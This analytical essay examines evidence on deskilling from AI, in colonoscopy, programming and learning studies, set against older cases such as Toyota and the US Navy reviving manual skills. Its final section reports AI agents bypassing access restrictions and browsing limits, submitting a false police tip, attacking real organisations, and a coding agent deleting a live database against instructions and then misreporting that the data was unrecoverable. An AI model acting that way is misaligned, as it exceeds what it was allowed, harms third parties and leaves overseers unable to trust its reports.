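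Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently. They suggest that AI may look good in randomised trials partly because participating doctors get worse at examinations without it. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking whether the doctors doing the unassisted examinations in each trial had also been using AI. Zhou's own unit at Stanford tried a similar system for three months, saw no benefit and stopped using it.

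Another published objection, which Margondai and colleagues repeat, is that other measures did not fall significantly. This objection is weak because the average number of adenomas found per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The detection rate fell by a similar proportion. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, which is more reassuring, but these are rare enough that a modest decline would be hard to detect.

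Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist that they had not expected the decline to be larger in clinics with higher starting rates. The rate fell by 12.1 points in the clinic that started at 39.7 percent, and by less in the two that started near 22 percent. Some of this is probably chance. An unusually high rate over three months is usually partly luck, and the clinic's next result will tend to be closer to average. The paper mentions this possibility.

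If AI did make these doctors worse, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, because they still did 47 percent of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such help become less motivated and less focused when deciding alone. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. A change in attention might disappear sooner than a loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI.

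### When Norwegian clinics took the AI away

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in total. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a finding the doctors could judge without waiting for laboratory results.

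| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The published odds ratios imply that the experienced doctors' final rate was plausibly between about 23 and 31 percent. A decline proportional to Poland's would have taken them to about 22 percent, just below that range. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a lasting loss of that size, but it does not rule out a smaller one. Three of the six experienced doctors found polyps more often at the end than at the start, and the other three found them less often.

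The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss in Poland may have been temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they had little reason to depend on it.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues was also reassuring, because detection in examinations without AI kept improving over three years, especially among doctors who were already good at it. But a letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. It suggests that the AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. This explanation is uncertain because the study did not randomise patients.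 If it is right, practising without AI would not solve the problem, because the harm happens while the AI is on.

The results from the less experienced Norwegians are a first but weak test of never-skilling among doctors. Their rate did not fall after AI, but the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, and less experienced doctors should improve with practice in that time. The trial had no comparison group that learned without AI, so it cannot show whether they would have improved more without it. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

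*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, the Polish one.

### Lost skill and missed learning

Researchers outside medicine have randomly assigned some people to use AI and then taken it away, which avoids the problem of a changing mix of patients. Most of these experiments measure how much people learn in a short session, so they are better evidence about never-skilling (failing to acquire a skill in the first place) than about the loss of an established skill.

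Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave American adults fraction problems or reading questions. Some could ask a chatbot for help, and it already had the answers to the fraction problems. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more questions to work on alone. Participants could skip any question, and their pay did not depend on getting it right.

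| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could reach 3 by copying its answers. As a result, the researchers removed 43 of 163 participants from the comparison group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before introducing the chatbot. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

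Part of the gap is probably due to practice that the AI group missed, since many of them had copied answers while the comparison group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems by themselves. The rest may be due to effort, as Liu and colleagues think that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, so people give up sooner. Ten minutes with a chatbot cannot have made adults forget the fractions they learned at school. The study tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

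The logic-puzzle study measured learning more directly, because it tested people both before and after the AI was available. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, asked 124 American graduates to put six objects in order using a set of clues. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to a simulated AI, then alone again. The AI revealed the position of one object at a time, always correctly, for a small deduction from the participant's score.

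People without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those who could buy expensive AI help and 1.32 for those who could buy cheap AI help. Every group improved on average, so the AI did not take away an existing skill, but it may have slowed learning. The evidence for slower learning is weak, because the difference between no help and cheap help passes only a lenient statistical test and all the groups were equally accurate at the end. The cheap-help group took longer over each puzzle, at 112 seconds compared with 92 for the group without AI.

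Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a situation closer to ordinary work. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The paper reports this as a 17 percent difference, although 4.15 divided by 27 is about 15 percent. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. The AI group was not significantly faster. The largest gap was in questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

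More than half of these programmers had at least seven years' experience, and the gap appeared at every level. Never-skilling can therefore affect experienced programmers too, since they are still beginners with an unfamiliar library. The chatbot was an older model, GPT-4o, and people had to type their questions to it. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to reduce learning more, because agents require less thought from the user, but did not test one.

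Employers would have trouble noticing this kind of loss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that workplace data record how people use existing skills much better than whether they are forming new ones. A programmer who finishes a task with AI looks equally productive whether or not they learned anything from it. Controlled studies can measure learning, but only on a small scale, so the paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning across the workforce.

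### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the chatbot:

| How people used the chatbot | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
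| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who used AI but kept thinking about the code scored about as well as the group without AI, or better. Those who asked the AI conceptual questions were also nearly as fast as those who delegated everything to it. But the groups were very small and participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may have done well because they were more curious or more able.

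The same caution applies to the fraction problems. In Liu's second experiment, people who said they had used the chatbot mainly for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems without it, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints. The two groups had similar scores beforehand, so a difference in ability is less likely to explain the gap, but a difference in motivation still could. Wu and colleagues found that the share of time people spent thinking before asking for help weakly predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests did not.

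Stronger evidence comes from experiments that randomly assigned people to different designs. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised fractions. The study's chatbot explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only if someone asked for it. On a later test, people who had practised with the chatbot got 62 percent of the questions right, compared with 65 percent for those who had practised without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40 percent of the chatbot users ever asked for a full answer. The small effort of asking may have protected their learning, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss like the one in Liu's second experiment.

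Some participants also saw messages between problems about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their own practice. The messages roughly halved the odds of their asking for a full answer. After taking one answer, people took another on the next problem 56 percent of the time with the messages and 70 percent without them. Their test results improved too, although the improvement only just reached significance on a one-sided test. People who saw the messages did about as well as those who had never had AI, so the messages seem to have prevented a loss without adding extra learning.

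Maier and colleagues also tried rewarding people for relying less on AI. A correct answer earned 10 points if people had used no AI or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate step and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. People consulted the chatbot less, but they did no better on the test. Such a reward may discourage useful questions as well as copying.

Designers can also make the chatbot withhold answers. Maier and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam than students without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions prevented this. But students can avoid such limits by opening another chatbot, and weaker students may become discouraged when they cannot get an answer.

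### Who practises without AI on purpose

Organised practice without AI seems rare, but one web search is weak evidence. Most of the results were about software companies and their employees. The search found no university that had returned to handwritten or oral examinations, no medical body that tells doctors to work unassisted at set times, and no AI company whose staff practise without AI, though such cases may well exist.

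The clearest example from an employer is a team exercise that Atlassian, a software company, publishes for others to use. It includes one workday of using AI wherever possible and another without it. Atlassian says the aim is to learn where AI helps and where people are "better off without it", not to comply perfectly. The exercise is voluntary and does not test anyone's skill. One day without AI gives people little practice, though it might show them what they have forgotten.

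Individual programmers have set themselves stricter rules. In *No AI Mondays*, Adamakis (2025), a senior engineer, describes giving up AI one day a week because of a growing worry about "atrophy", without a failure or an employer's order prompting it. The rule resembles Bainbridge's advice to operators to take manual control for a short time in every shift, except that nobody else enforces it. With only one person's habit and no comparison, the account cannot show whether the rule works.

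A few small companies have gone further, if anonymous posts in an August 2026 online discussion, *Do you know of any company that went back to hand-written code?*, are accurate. Someone at a firm with 15 engineers still used AI for routine parts of the product. The head of a startup was considering rewriting its core without AI, because AI had made it too easy for a developer to produce messy code and unnecessary features. The rewrite would return control of the work to people, but the reason for it was product quality, and the post doesn't indicate that the developer had lost any skill.

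Other employers are pushing harder in the opposite direction. The medical booking company Zocdoc describes its policy in *We Told 300 Engineers to Stop Writing Code. Here's What Happened*. It adopted the policy after AI models arrived that could finish in one attempt work that had taken hours. In February 2026 the technology company Colorkrew ran a week-long workshop and barred participants from writing code by hand, as it recounts in *Why AI Must Become a Core Engineering Capability*. Futurism reports that Meta and others have ranked employees by how much AI they use. It also reports that programmers complain of reviewing code instead of writing it and feel their skills fading. An engineer at such a company who practises by hand may look less productive, much as a pilot who disconnects the autopilot risks a call from the safety department.

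Medical bodies worried about deskilling before anyone had measured it. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned about the risk in 2019, according to Budzyń and colleagues, and has since published a curriculum for using AI safely. The most regular AI-free practice in any of these studies was a side effect of trial design. The Polish clinics' AI system turned off automatically on set dates to provide a comparison, and the doctors had no choice about it. If AI did make them worse, doing nearly half their examinations without it was not enough to prevent that. If it did not, the study provides no evidence that they needed the practice.

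Some elite student programming contests prohibit AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete without any enforced limit on AI. For most users, stronger signs of AI use in their practice records went with slower improvement. This was not true of users who had reached the elite contests. Among recent entrants to one of those contests, those who had shifted further towards using AI when practising tended to do better in the contest.

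The paper's explanation is that the contests filter out people who let AI do their practice for them and admit those who use it to practise better. A contest or examination without AI can therefore identify who has the skill, and it gives people a reason to acquire it. But occasionally taking such a test may not teach the skill to everyone else, because the elite contestants were already unusually able and motivated.

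Any such test also needs supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In another group, about 25 percent still used it after explicit warnings. The researchers got reliable results only when they moved to a different recruitment platform and recorded everyone's screen.

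## What set off each reversal and what made it possible

Hardly anyone apart from a few programmers and small firms has organised regular practice without AI, so the older cases are the best guide to what leads people to do it. The carmaker Toyota is also one of these cases, because it put some factory workers back on hand production.

| Case | Trigger | Who decided | What came back | Did practice follow? |
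|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy | An enemy could jam or destroy GPS, and electronics break down | The Chief of Naval Operations | Lessons, and later an order to practise at sea | Patchily, as crews often skipped the daily routine |
| Merchant shipping | The same threat to GPS | Nobody yet, as governments must agree by 2030 | Nothing, because officers never stopped learning the sextant | Rarely at sea |
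| Airline pilots | Fatal crashes | Congress and regulators | Manual flying in simulators | In simulators, but little on ordinary flights |
| Children's smartphones | A harm that families found hard to escape alone | Parents, then schools and legislators | Hours or years without a phone | Yes, during school hours |
| Toyota | Workers no longer understood the machines well enough to improve them | The company's president | Hand production in a small part of each Japanese factory | Yes, at least for training |

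### Four kinds of trigger

By 2015 GPS had run for two decades without anyone shutting it off, as the Associated Press noted. That record is good evidence about ordinary faults, but very little evidence about an enemy who would save an attack for a war. The Navy also wanted a backup for ordinary breakdowns and a return to basics, but it could have given both reasons in 1998, when the Naval Academy was cutting celestial navigation. Jamming had become a much bigger worry since then.

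Deaths led to the only binding rule on hand flying. Of the three crashes, only Asiana 214 clearly involved pilots who depended on automation. The other two crews had never properly learned the skills they lacked. The Navy's quartermasters likewise got more celestial training after two collisions that celestial navigation would not have prevented. Deaths that investigators blame on poor skills seem to be enough to prompt more training, whether or not automation had eroded those skills.

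Parents objected to the effects of smartphones even though the phones worked as their makers intended. Each family found it hard to refuse a phone because other children had them, and a warning or a course would not have changed that. Parents needed to act at the same time, and pledges let them do so before most governments did anything.

Toyota worried about losing the understanding it needed to improve its machines. Its managers believed that only people who could do the work by hand would know how to build better automation.

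### Toyota's return to hand forging

*Gods edging out robots at Toyota facility* (The Japan Times, April 2014) described a corner of Toyota's oldest plant, Honsha, where people had replaced robots and were pounding glowing metal into crankshafts. The "gods" were the experienced masters of the past, who, according to Mitsuru Kawai, "could make anything". Kawai had been with Toyota for half a century, and its president, Akio Toyoda, had chosen him to promote craftsmanship. According to the NZ Herald's copy of the same Bloomberg report, Toyota had already introduced about 100 manual workspaces across its Japanese factories over the previous three years.

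Kawai's concern began with Toyota's plants in developing countries, which still did much of their work by hand. He feared that colleagues from Japan could now offer them only verbal advice, "like a pundit", according to Toyota UK's *TNGA explained*. When Jeffrey Liker, an engineering professor who has written several books on Toyota, visited Honsha in July 2013, he found that the younger workers there had only ever known automation. Gray's *Applying the Toyota Production System (TPS) to Automated Manufacturing Processes* describes a workforce that had never learned manual skills, more than one that had lost them.

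The hand work is meant to improve the machines. Toyota stops an automated process and has skilled workers do it manually. The workers notice wasted metal or movement, and engineers use their findings to reprogram or rebuild the equipment. Toshio Ando, who teaches hand forging at another plant, says in Toyota Times' *#3 Toshio Ando, a master of forging* (2021) that people have to picture how the material changes shape inside a machine before they can solve a problem there. Kawai also made trainees draw by hand what was happening inside the machines and look for causes of defects as they drew.

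Toyota reported that the crankshaft line at Honsha was 96 percent shorter than three years earlier and that material waste had fallen by about 10 percent. Liker adds that the forging lines became half as complex, and that a year of the drawing exercise cut defects from 2,004 a year to almost none.

These figures come from Toyota or from a visitor it was hosting, and none of them compares the results with those of a line where engineers tried equally hard without the hand work. The fall in defects, if it was due to the drawing, did not require anyone to pick up a hammer. Liker's second article, Gray's *Replacing Robots with People at Toyota*, gives a 50 percent cut in floor space, but that was for a training line and may not contradict the 96 percent. Other numbers cannot be literally true. Liker writes that Kawai's task for 50 years was to raise productivity by 2 percent every month. If he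 had succeeded:

productivity after 50 years = 1.02⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 145,000 times the starting level

It can only have been a target. There is good evidence that Toyota brought back hand production, but the evidence for what it gained comes mostly from the company itself.

Toyota also had a financial reason to bring back manual work. Liker points out that robots are expensive to buy and maintain whether or not cars are selling, and that these fixed costs contributed to Toyota's first loss in fifty years after the 2008 financial crisis. Some manual work may have returned simply because it was more flexible in a slump. That explanation doesn't fit the manual training line at Honsha very well, since Toyota UK describes it as 50 percent less efficient than a fully automated one and says the company keeps it to train engineers.

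Toyota has kept automating since then. In 2021 Ando was still teaching trainees to shape metal with a hand-held hammer, although machines did most of the production forging. In January 2025, robots took over the last three jobs on a line at the Kamigo engine plant that joins pistons to their connecting rods. A team leader says in Toyota Times' *How Automation, Digitalization & Diversity Drive the Kamigo Plant's Evolution* (2025) that experience from the days of hand assembly helped, even with details such as the slight tilt at which the robot picks up a part. In Toyota Times' *Oyaji Kawai Talks Creative Ideas* (2025), Kawai likewise says Toyota brings in people who paint and weld better than its robots to pass on their skills. He also warns that automating a difficult task too early creates a "black box" that nobody in the plant can fix. It is unclear how many of the 100 manual workspaces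 remain.

### Why orders outran practice

At Toyota, as in the Navy and the airlines, people regained a skill while machines kept doing the routine work. While Kawai was opening manual lines, 760 robots took part in 96 percent of the production process at Toyota's Motomachi plant. Warships still navigate by GPS, and airliners still fly on autopilot. One of the first Naval Academy students to take the new lessons told NPR that she had never expected to navigate by the stars. She relied on GPS in daily life, and her instructor saw no problem with that.

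The phone restrictions, by contrast, removed the device for part of the day or part of childhood and left children to develop attention and friendships on their own.

This difference helps explain why some orders changed behaviour more than others. A teacher can see a phone on a desk, and personal phone use in class fell steeply in schools that locked phones in pouches. But nobody notices a missed star sight while GPS is working. In *Ships Must Practice Celestial Navigation*, O'Donnell and Chlaupek (2025) point out that the Navy trains with live weapons, real smoke and real submarines, yet does not regularly practise crossing an ocean without GPS. A decade after the Navy made a day's celestial work compulsory, they thought the fleet had still not embraced the habit.

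Merchant ships have a similar problem. The Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *Looking to the heavens once more* says that the average ship's sextant lies in a chartroom drawer and "rarely sees the light of day" unless the master insists. The airline regulators had even less control over everyday practice, because they advised pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights but did not require it.

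Toyota partly solved this problem. Its manual training line makes part of the transmission for the Hiace van, so there will be a shortage of parts if people stop doing the hand work. A navigator's star sight, by contrast, is useful mainly as practice, because the ship can reach port without it.

### What made relearning possible

The Navy and Toyota both borrowed from places that had kept the older methods. The US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, helped both Annapolis and the crew of USS Benfold. Toyota turned to its first overseas factory, in São Bernardo, Brazil. In the 1970s Taiichi Ohno, who developed the company's production system, had gone there to rescue a business that sold too few vehicles to justify much machinery. According to Toyota Times' *Toyota's First Overseas Plant Bids Farewell but Leaves a Timeless Legacy* (2024), the Brazilian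 workers learned to switch a forging line from one product to another in 15 minutes, compared with an hour in Japan, and Japanese employees began coming to learn from them. Kawai later had the old line shipped to Honsha. (Liker dates it to about 75 years before his visit, but the Brazilian plant only opened in 1962.)

Toyota did this just in time, if Jobs & Hire's *In among the robots, veteran Toyota staffer says manual labor is key* (2015) is right that Kawai was the last surviving employee to have worked with Ohno. The Navigation Foundation's veteran navigators were dying by the time the Navy wanted celestial navigation back, which shows what can happen to an organisation that waits. But having teachers does not by itself lead to a decision to revive a skill. Merchant shipping has plenty of them because its colleges still have to teach the sextant, yet governments are discussing how much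 of that teaching to cut.

How cheap and safe it is to practise seems to affect what happens after the decision to revive a skill more than the decision itself. At sea, practice can cost almost no money, but it takes time, and navigators had little to spare. O'Donnell and Chlaupek suggest that a navigator start by unplugging the GPS receiver from the emergency navigation laptop and updating the ship's position from star sights for a few days. They say that Essex's junior officers loved their voyage without electronics, and that it saved fuel because nobody kept making small turns to stay exactly on the line on the screen. Practice is riskier for airlines, because a pilot who does it badly can damage an aircraft full of people. Regulators still made practice compulsory after the crashes, but in simulators.

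Having an authority who could order the change mattered a great deal. The heads of the Navy and Toyota could each do so. Parents had no such authority over one another, so they relied on pledges instead until schools and legislatures stepped in. The International Maritime Organization needs many governments to agree, and its working group received 154 proposals on deck and engine training alone, according to the Nautical Institute. More than 37 of the countries that register ships supported letting simulators replace some time at sea. The provisional outcomes show no comparable support for keeping or dropping the sextant.

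Even a powerful authority needs willing subordinates to bring a skill back. The Navy's most senior officer could put celestial navigation back in the curriculum, but Annapolis then taught so little of it that Ocean Navigator called the subject a "stepchild". At sea, its use depended on individual captains, and Essex's navigator thought most of them would have refused to make the Essex voyage.

The tasks that people relearned also had a clear standard. Navigators can measure how many miles a star fix is from the true position, and pilots can measure how far an aircraft is from its approach path. This helps only if someone takes the measurements, and most of the airlines that auditors visited did not even analyse how much their pilots used the autopilot. The FAA also knew what a good approach looked like but had no evidence for requiring any particular number of hours of practice. The phone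 campaigns have the opposite difficulty, because anyone can check whether a child has a phone, but it is much harder to tell whether the child has become better at concentrating.

Merchant shipping had nearly everything on this list. Jamming had become a real threat in the Gulf, there were teachers and a clear standard, and officers could check their compass against the sun for free. The threat still did not settle the question of celestial navigation, because governments were slow to agree and the sextant was the wrong tool for crowded straits. Jamming was a strong reason to have a fallback skill, but it did not show that the skill should be celestial navigation.

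### Skills that nobody organised to restore

Drivers have lost the skill of map reading because they rely on the same satellites that displaced the sextant. No organised campaign encourages ordinary motorists to practise with a paper map, though one would be easy to run. Many older drivers could teach the skill, a Sunday outing costs little, licensing authorities could add map reading to the driving test, and anyone can tell whether a driver has reached the right town.

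Drivers who depend on navigation apps lack a trigger for relearning to read maps. Someone could jam a car's GPS, but the driver can stop, read the road signs or ask for directions. Wrong turns seldom kill anyone, so crash investigators have little reason to ask whether a driver could read a map. One person's dependence on an app doesn't make it harder for a neighbour to manage without one. The companies that make navigation apps need some people who understand maps, but they don't need millions of motorists to understand them.

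People would probably keep the older skill without any campaign if the technology broke down often. In an article that appeared in HeraldNet, former Army officer David Raymond described a base in Iraq in 2005 where the power failed regularly, sometimes because people had forgotten to refuel the generators. The soldiers always kept paper maps on the walls as well as digital ones on the screens. Phones work nearly every day, so their owners aren't regularly reminded that they need a backup.

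Mental arithmetic is a less clear-cut loss. Children still learn it, because schools teach it and some examinations prohibit calculators, and the classroom studies mentioned earlier found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Adults may lose the skill through disuse, but nobody organises refresher courses for them. If a calculator breaks, another is usually close at hand.

The same is true of the slide rule, which an associate dean at the Naval Academy compared to celestial navigation when the subject was under threat in the 1990s. But a second calculator still works when the first one fails, while a second GPS receiver depends on the same satellites as the first, and a jammer can block both. A skill that machines have replaced is much more valuable when the backup machines would fail together with the main one.

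Map reading and mental arithmetic suggest that favourable conditions do not produce a reversal without a trigger, and merchant shipping suggests that a trigger alone is not enough either. There are too few examples to conclude much more.

### Cases chosen because a reversal happened

All the main cases except merchant shipping are included because someone reversed course. This selection leaves out organisations that experienced a threat, a fatal accident or a loss of understanding and did nothing, so it cannot show how often such experiences lead to a reversal.

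The enabling conditions have the same weakness. Suppose that 80 percent of all tasks that machines have taken over have an authority that could order people to relearn them, and that this has no effect on whether anyone does. The chance of finding such an authority in four reversals picked at random would be:

0.8⁴ ≈ 41 percent

Even a condition shared by the Navy, the airlines, the schools and Toyota might have made no difference. A proper test would start with a list of automated skills drawn up without knowing which ones people later restored. Map reading and mental arithmetic are only a small step towards that, because they are familiar examples, not a random sample.

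The four triggers fit the cases well partly because they were drawn from them. At least one other reversal fits none of the four. On Jetwhine, an aviation blog, a former Navy pilot recalls joining Pan American World Airways in 1968, when it was dismissing its professional navigators and installing inertial navigation in its Boeing 707s. He writes that this "didn't work out well" and that in 1969 the airline sent its bottom 200 pilots, presumably the most junior, to navigator school. If the recollection is accurate, Pan Am needed the old skill because its replacement wasn't ready. Toyota had a similar experience at Kamigo, where it first tried robots on the piston line in 2008 but returned to hand assembly because its overseas plants lacked skilled maintenance staff.

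Retreats like these may be fairly common, but people have little reason to remember them once the machine improves. The Navy and Toyota publicised their reversals in press releases and company magazines. An organisation that tried to revive a skill and failed would have much less reason to tell anyone.

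## Would the same triggers arise with AI agents?

People who rely on AI have already faced something like each of the triggers that led to the older reversals. They have nearly always responded by changing the AI system, its permissions or its supplier.

| Trigger | Has it happened with AI? | Could people see it? | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of supply | Yes, for 19 days in June 2026 and in shorter outages | At once | Use another model, press for the old one back |
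| Traceable accidents | Yes, mostly with little harm | Sometimes only months later | Restrict the agent |
| Collective pressure | Yes | Yes | Limit AI's use or development |
| Loss of understanding | In places, probably | With difficulty | More monitoring, and a little coding by hand |

### Nineteen days without two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and applied to its own foreign employees too. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it disabled both models for everyone that day.

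The government feared that attackers could get past Fable's safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that researchers at Amazon had used the model to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same software flaws. On 26 June, Anthropic got permission to supply Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

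This looks like the GPS failure that the Navy prepared for, but few customers can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. Camille Stewart Gloster, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), said the halt would cut short an early window of experimentation. Some companies that run critical infrastructure had used a forerunner, Mythos Preview, since April. Suppose their staff had stopped looking for software flaws by hand altogether. At the rate in the 2025 meta-analysis of procedural skills:

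loss of accuracy = 0.08 × 2 months = 0.16 standard deviations

That would lower an average person to about the 44th percentile, a drop that few employers would notice. Anthropic's older models and its rivals' models also kept working, so customers did not have to go back to working unaided.

Many defenders asked for the models back. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led an open letter whose signatories included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, counted more than 150 signatures. The signatories complained that the government had taken the best models away from defenders, but also argued that these models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws. Both claims can be true, though the second implies that defenders had reasonable substitutes. BankInfoSecurity's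 *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reports that experts told operators of industrial equipment they didn't need Mythos.

Others looked for a supply that nobody could cut off. Li (2026), in *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？*, describes growing interest in open models, which a company can download and run on its own servers. Yash Patel, who heads the AI company Applied Compute, said his company had heard more from businesses wanting to avoid dependence on one supplier in the past month than in the previous year. Patel has a commercial interest in this, and Li notes that rising prices were pushing customers the same way. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that European politicians worried about their countries' dependence on American AI.

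Forrester's *Total Recall* similarly advised businesses to add the sudden loss of a model to their list of risks and to ask whether their software vendors had tested fallbacks. It also discussed plans for routing work between several models.

The coverage of those weeks mentions no employer that used them to practise working without AI. Some may have done so unreported, since practice is less newsworthy than an open letter. Nineteen days was long enough for a course like the 26-hour one the Navy gave its ships' navigators. But the Navy had taken years to decide on a course, and Anthropic's customers did not know whether the models would be gone for days or months.

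Ordinary outages are shorter still. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for a few hours. Most office workers can wait that long, and if a manager responded by organising lessons, they would take up far more time than the outage did.

A longer or wider cut-off could change this calculation. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an argument by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein that the US government has great power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that in October the administration still had not published the framework it was using to vet new models. Customers therefore have little basis for predicting the next withdrawal. The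 Navy restored celestial navigation because of a threat to GPS that had not yet materialised, so a business could in principle restore a skill it has given to AI before losing access. In June, however, businesses could use a slightly worse AI system, a cheaper option that the Navy lacked.

### Accidents that led to tighter limits

Air crashes led to more pilot training partly because investigators found that pilots had flown badly. An AI agent often works without a human operator, so someone investigating a failure is more likely to find a missing restriction or a faulty setting than a person who did the task badly.

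The accidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) fit this description. During tests and internal use, Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. They also used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

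Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing, with a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but they "did not rule out form submissions". Police said the tip had ended up as spam and never reached investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

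*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. The White House directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026). These are sensible responses to an agent with too much freedom, but nobody involved had lost a skill that a course could have restored.

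In more serious accidents that came to light in the summer, Claude models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. Fortune reported that one model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data because the company shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is the company's assessment of its own product, though it also planned an independent review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

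To find four such cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models had done, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If a person could check one transcript a minute and worked 2,000 hours a year:

time needed = 481,000,000 ÷ (60 × 2,000) ≈ 4,000 years

An AI agent's accident may be harder to notice than an airliner crash, because it could be a single record among a hundred million, which only another machine can search.

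In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur and Replit customer, reported that the company's coding agent had deleted a live database after he told it to make no more changes. The agent then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to keep the agent's test databases separate from live ones and to add a mode in which it could plan but not change code. Although Lemkin could see the accident at once and trace it to the agent, the remedy was still to restrict the agent.

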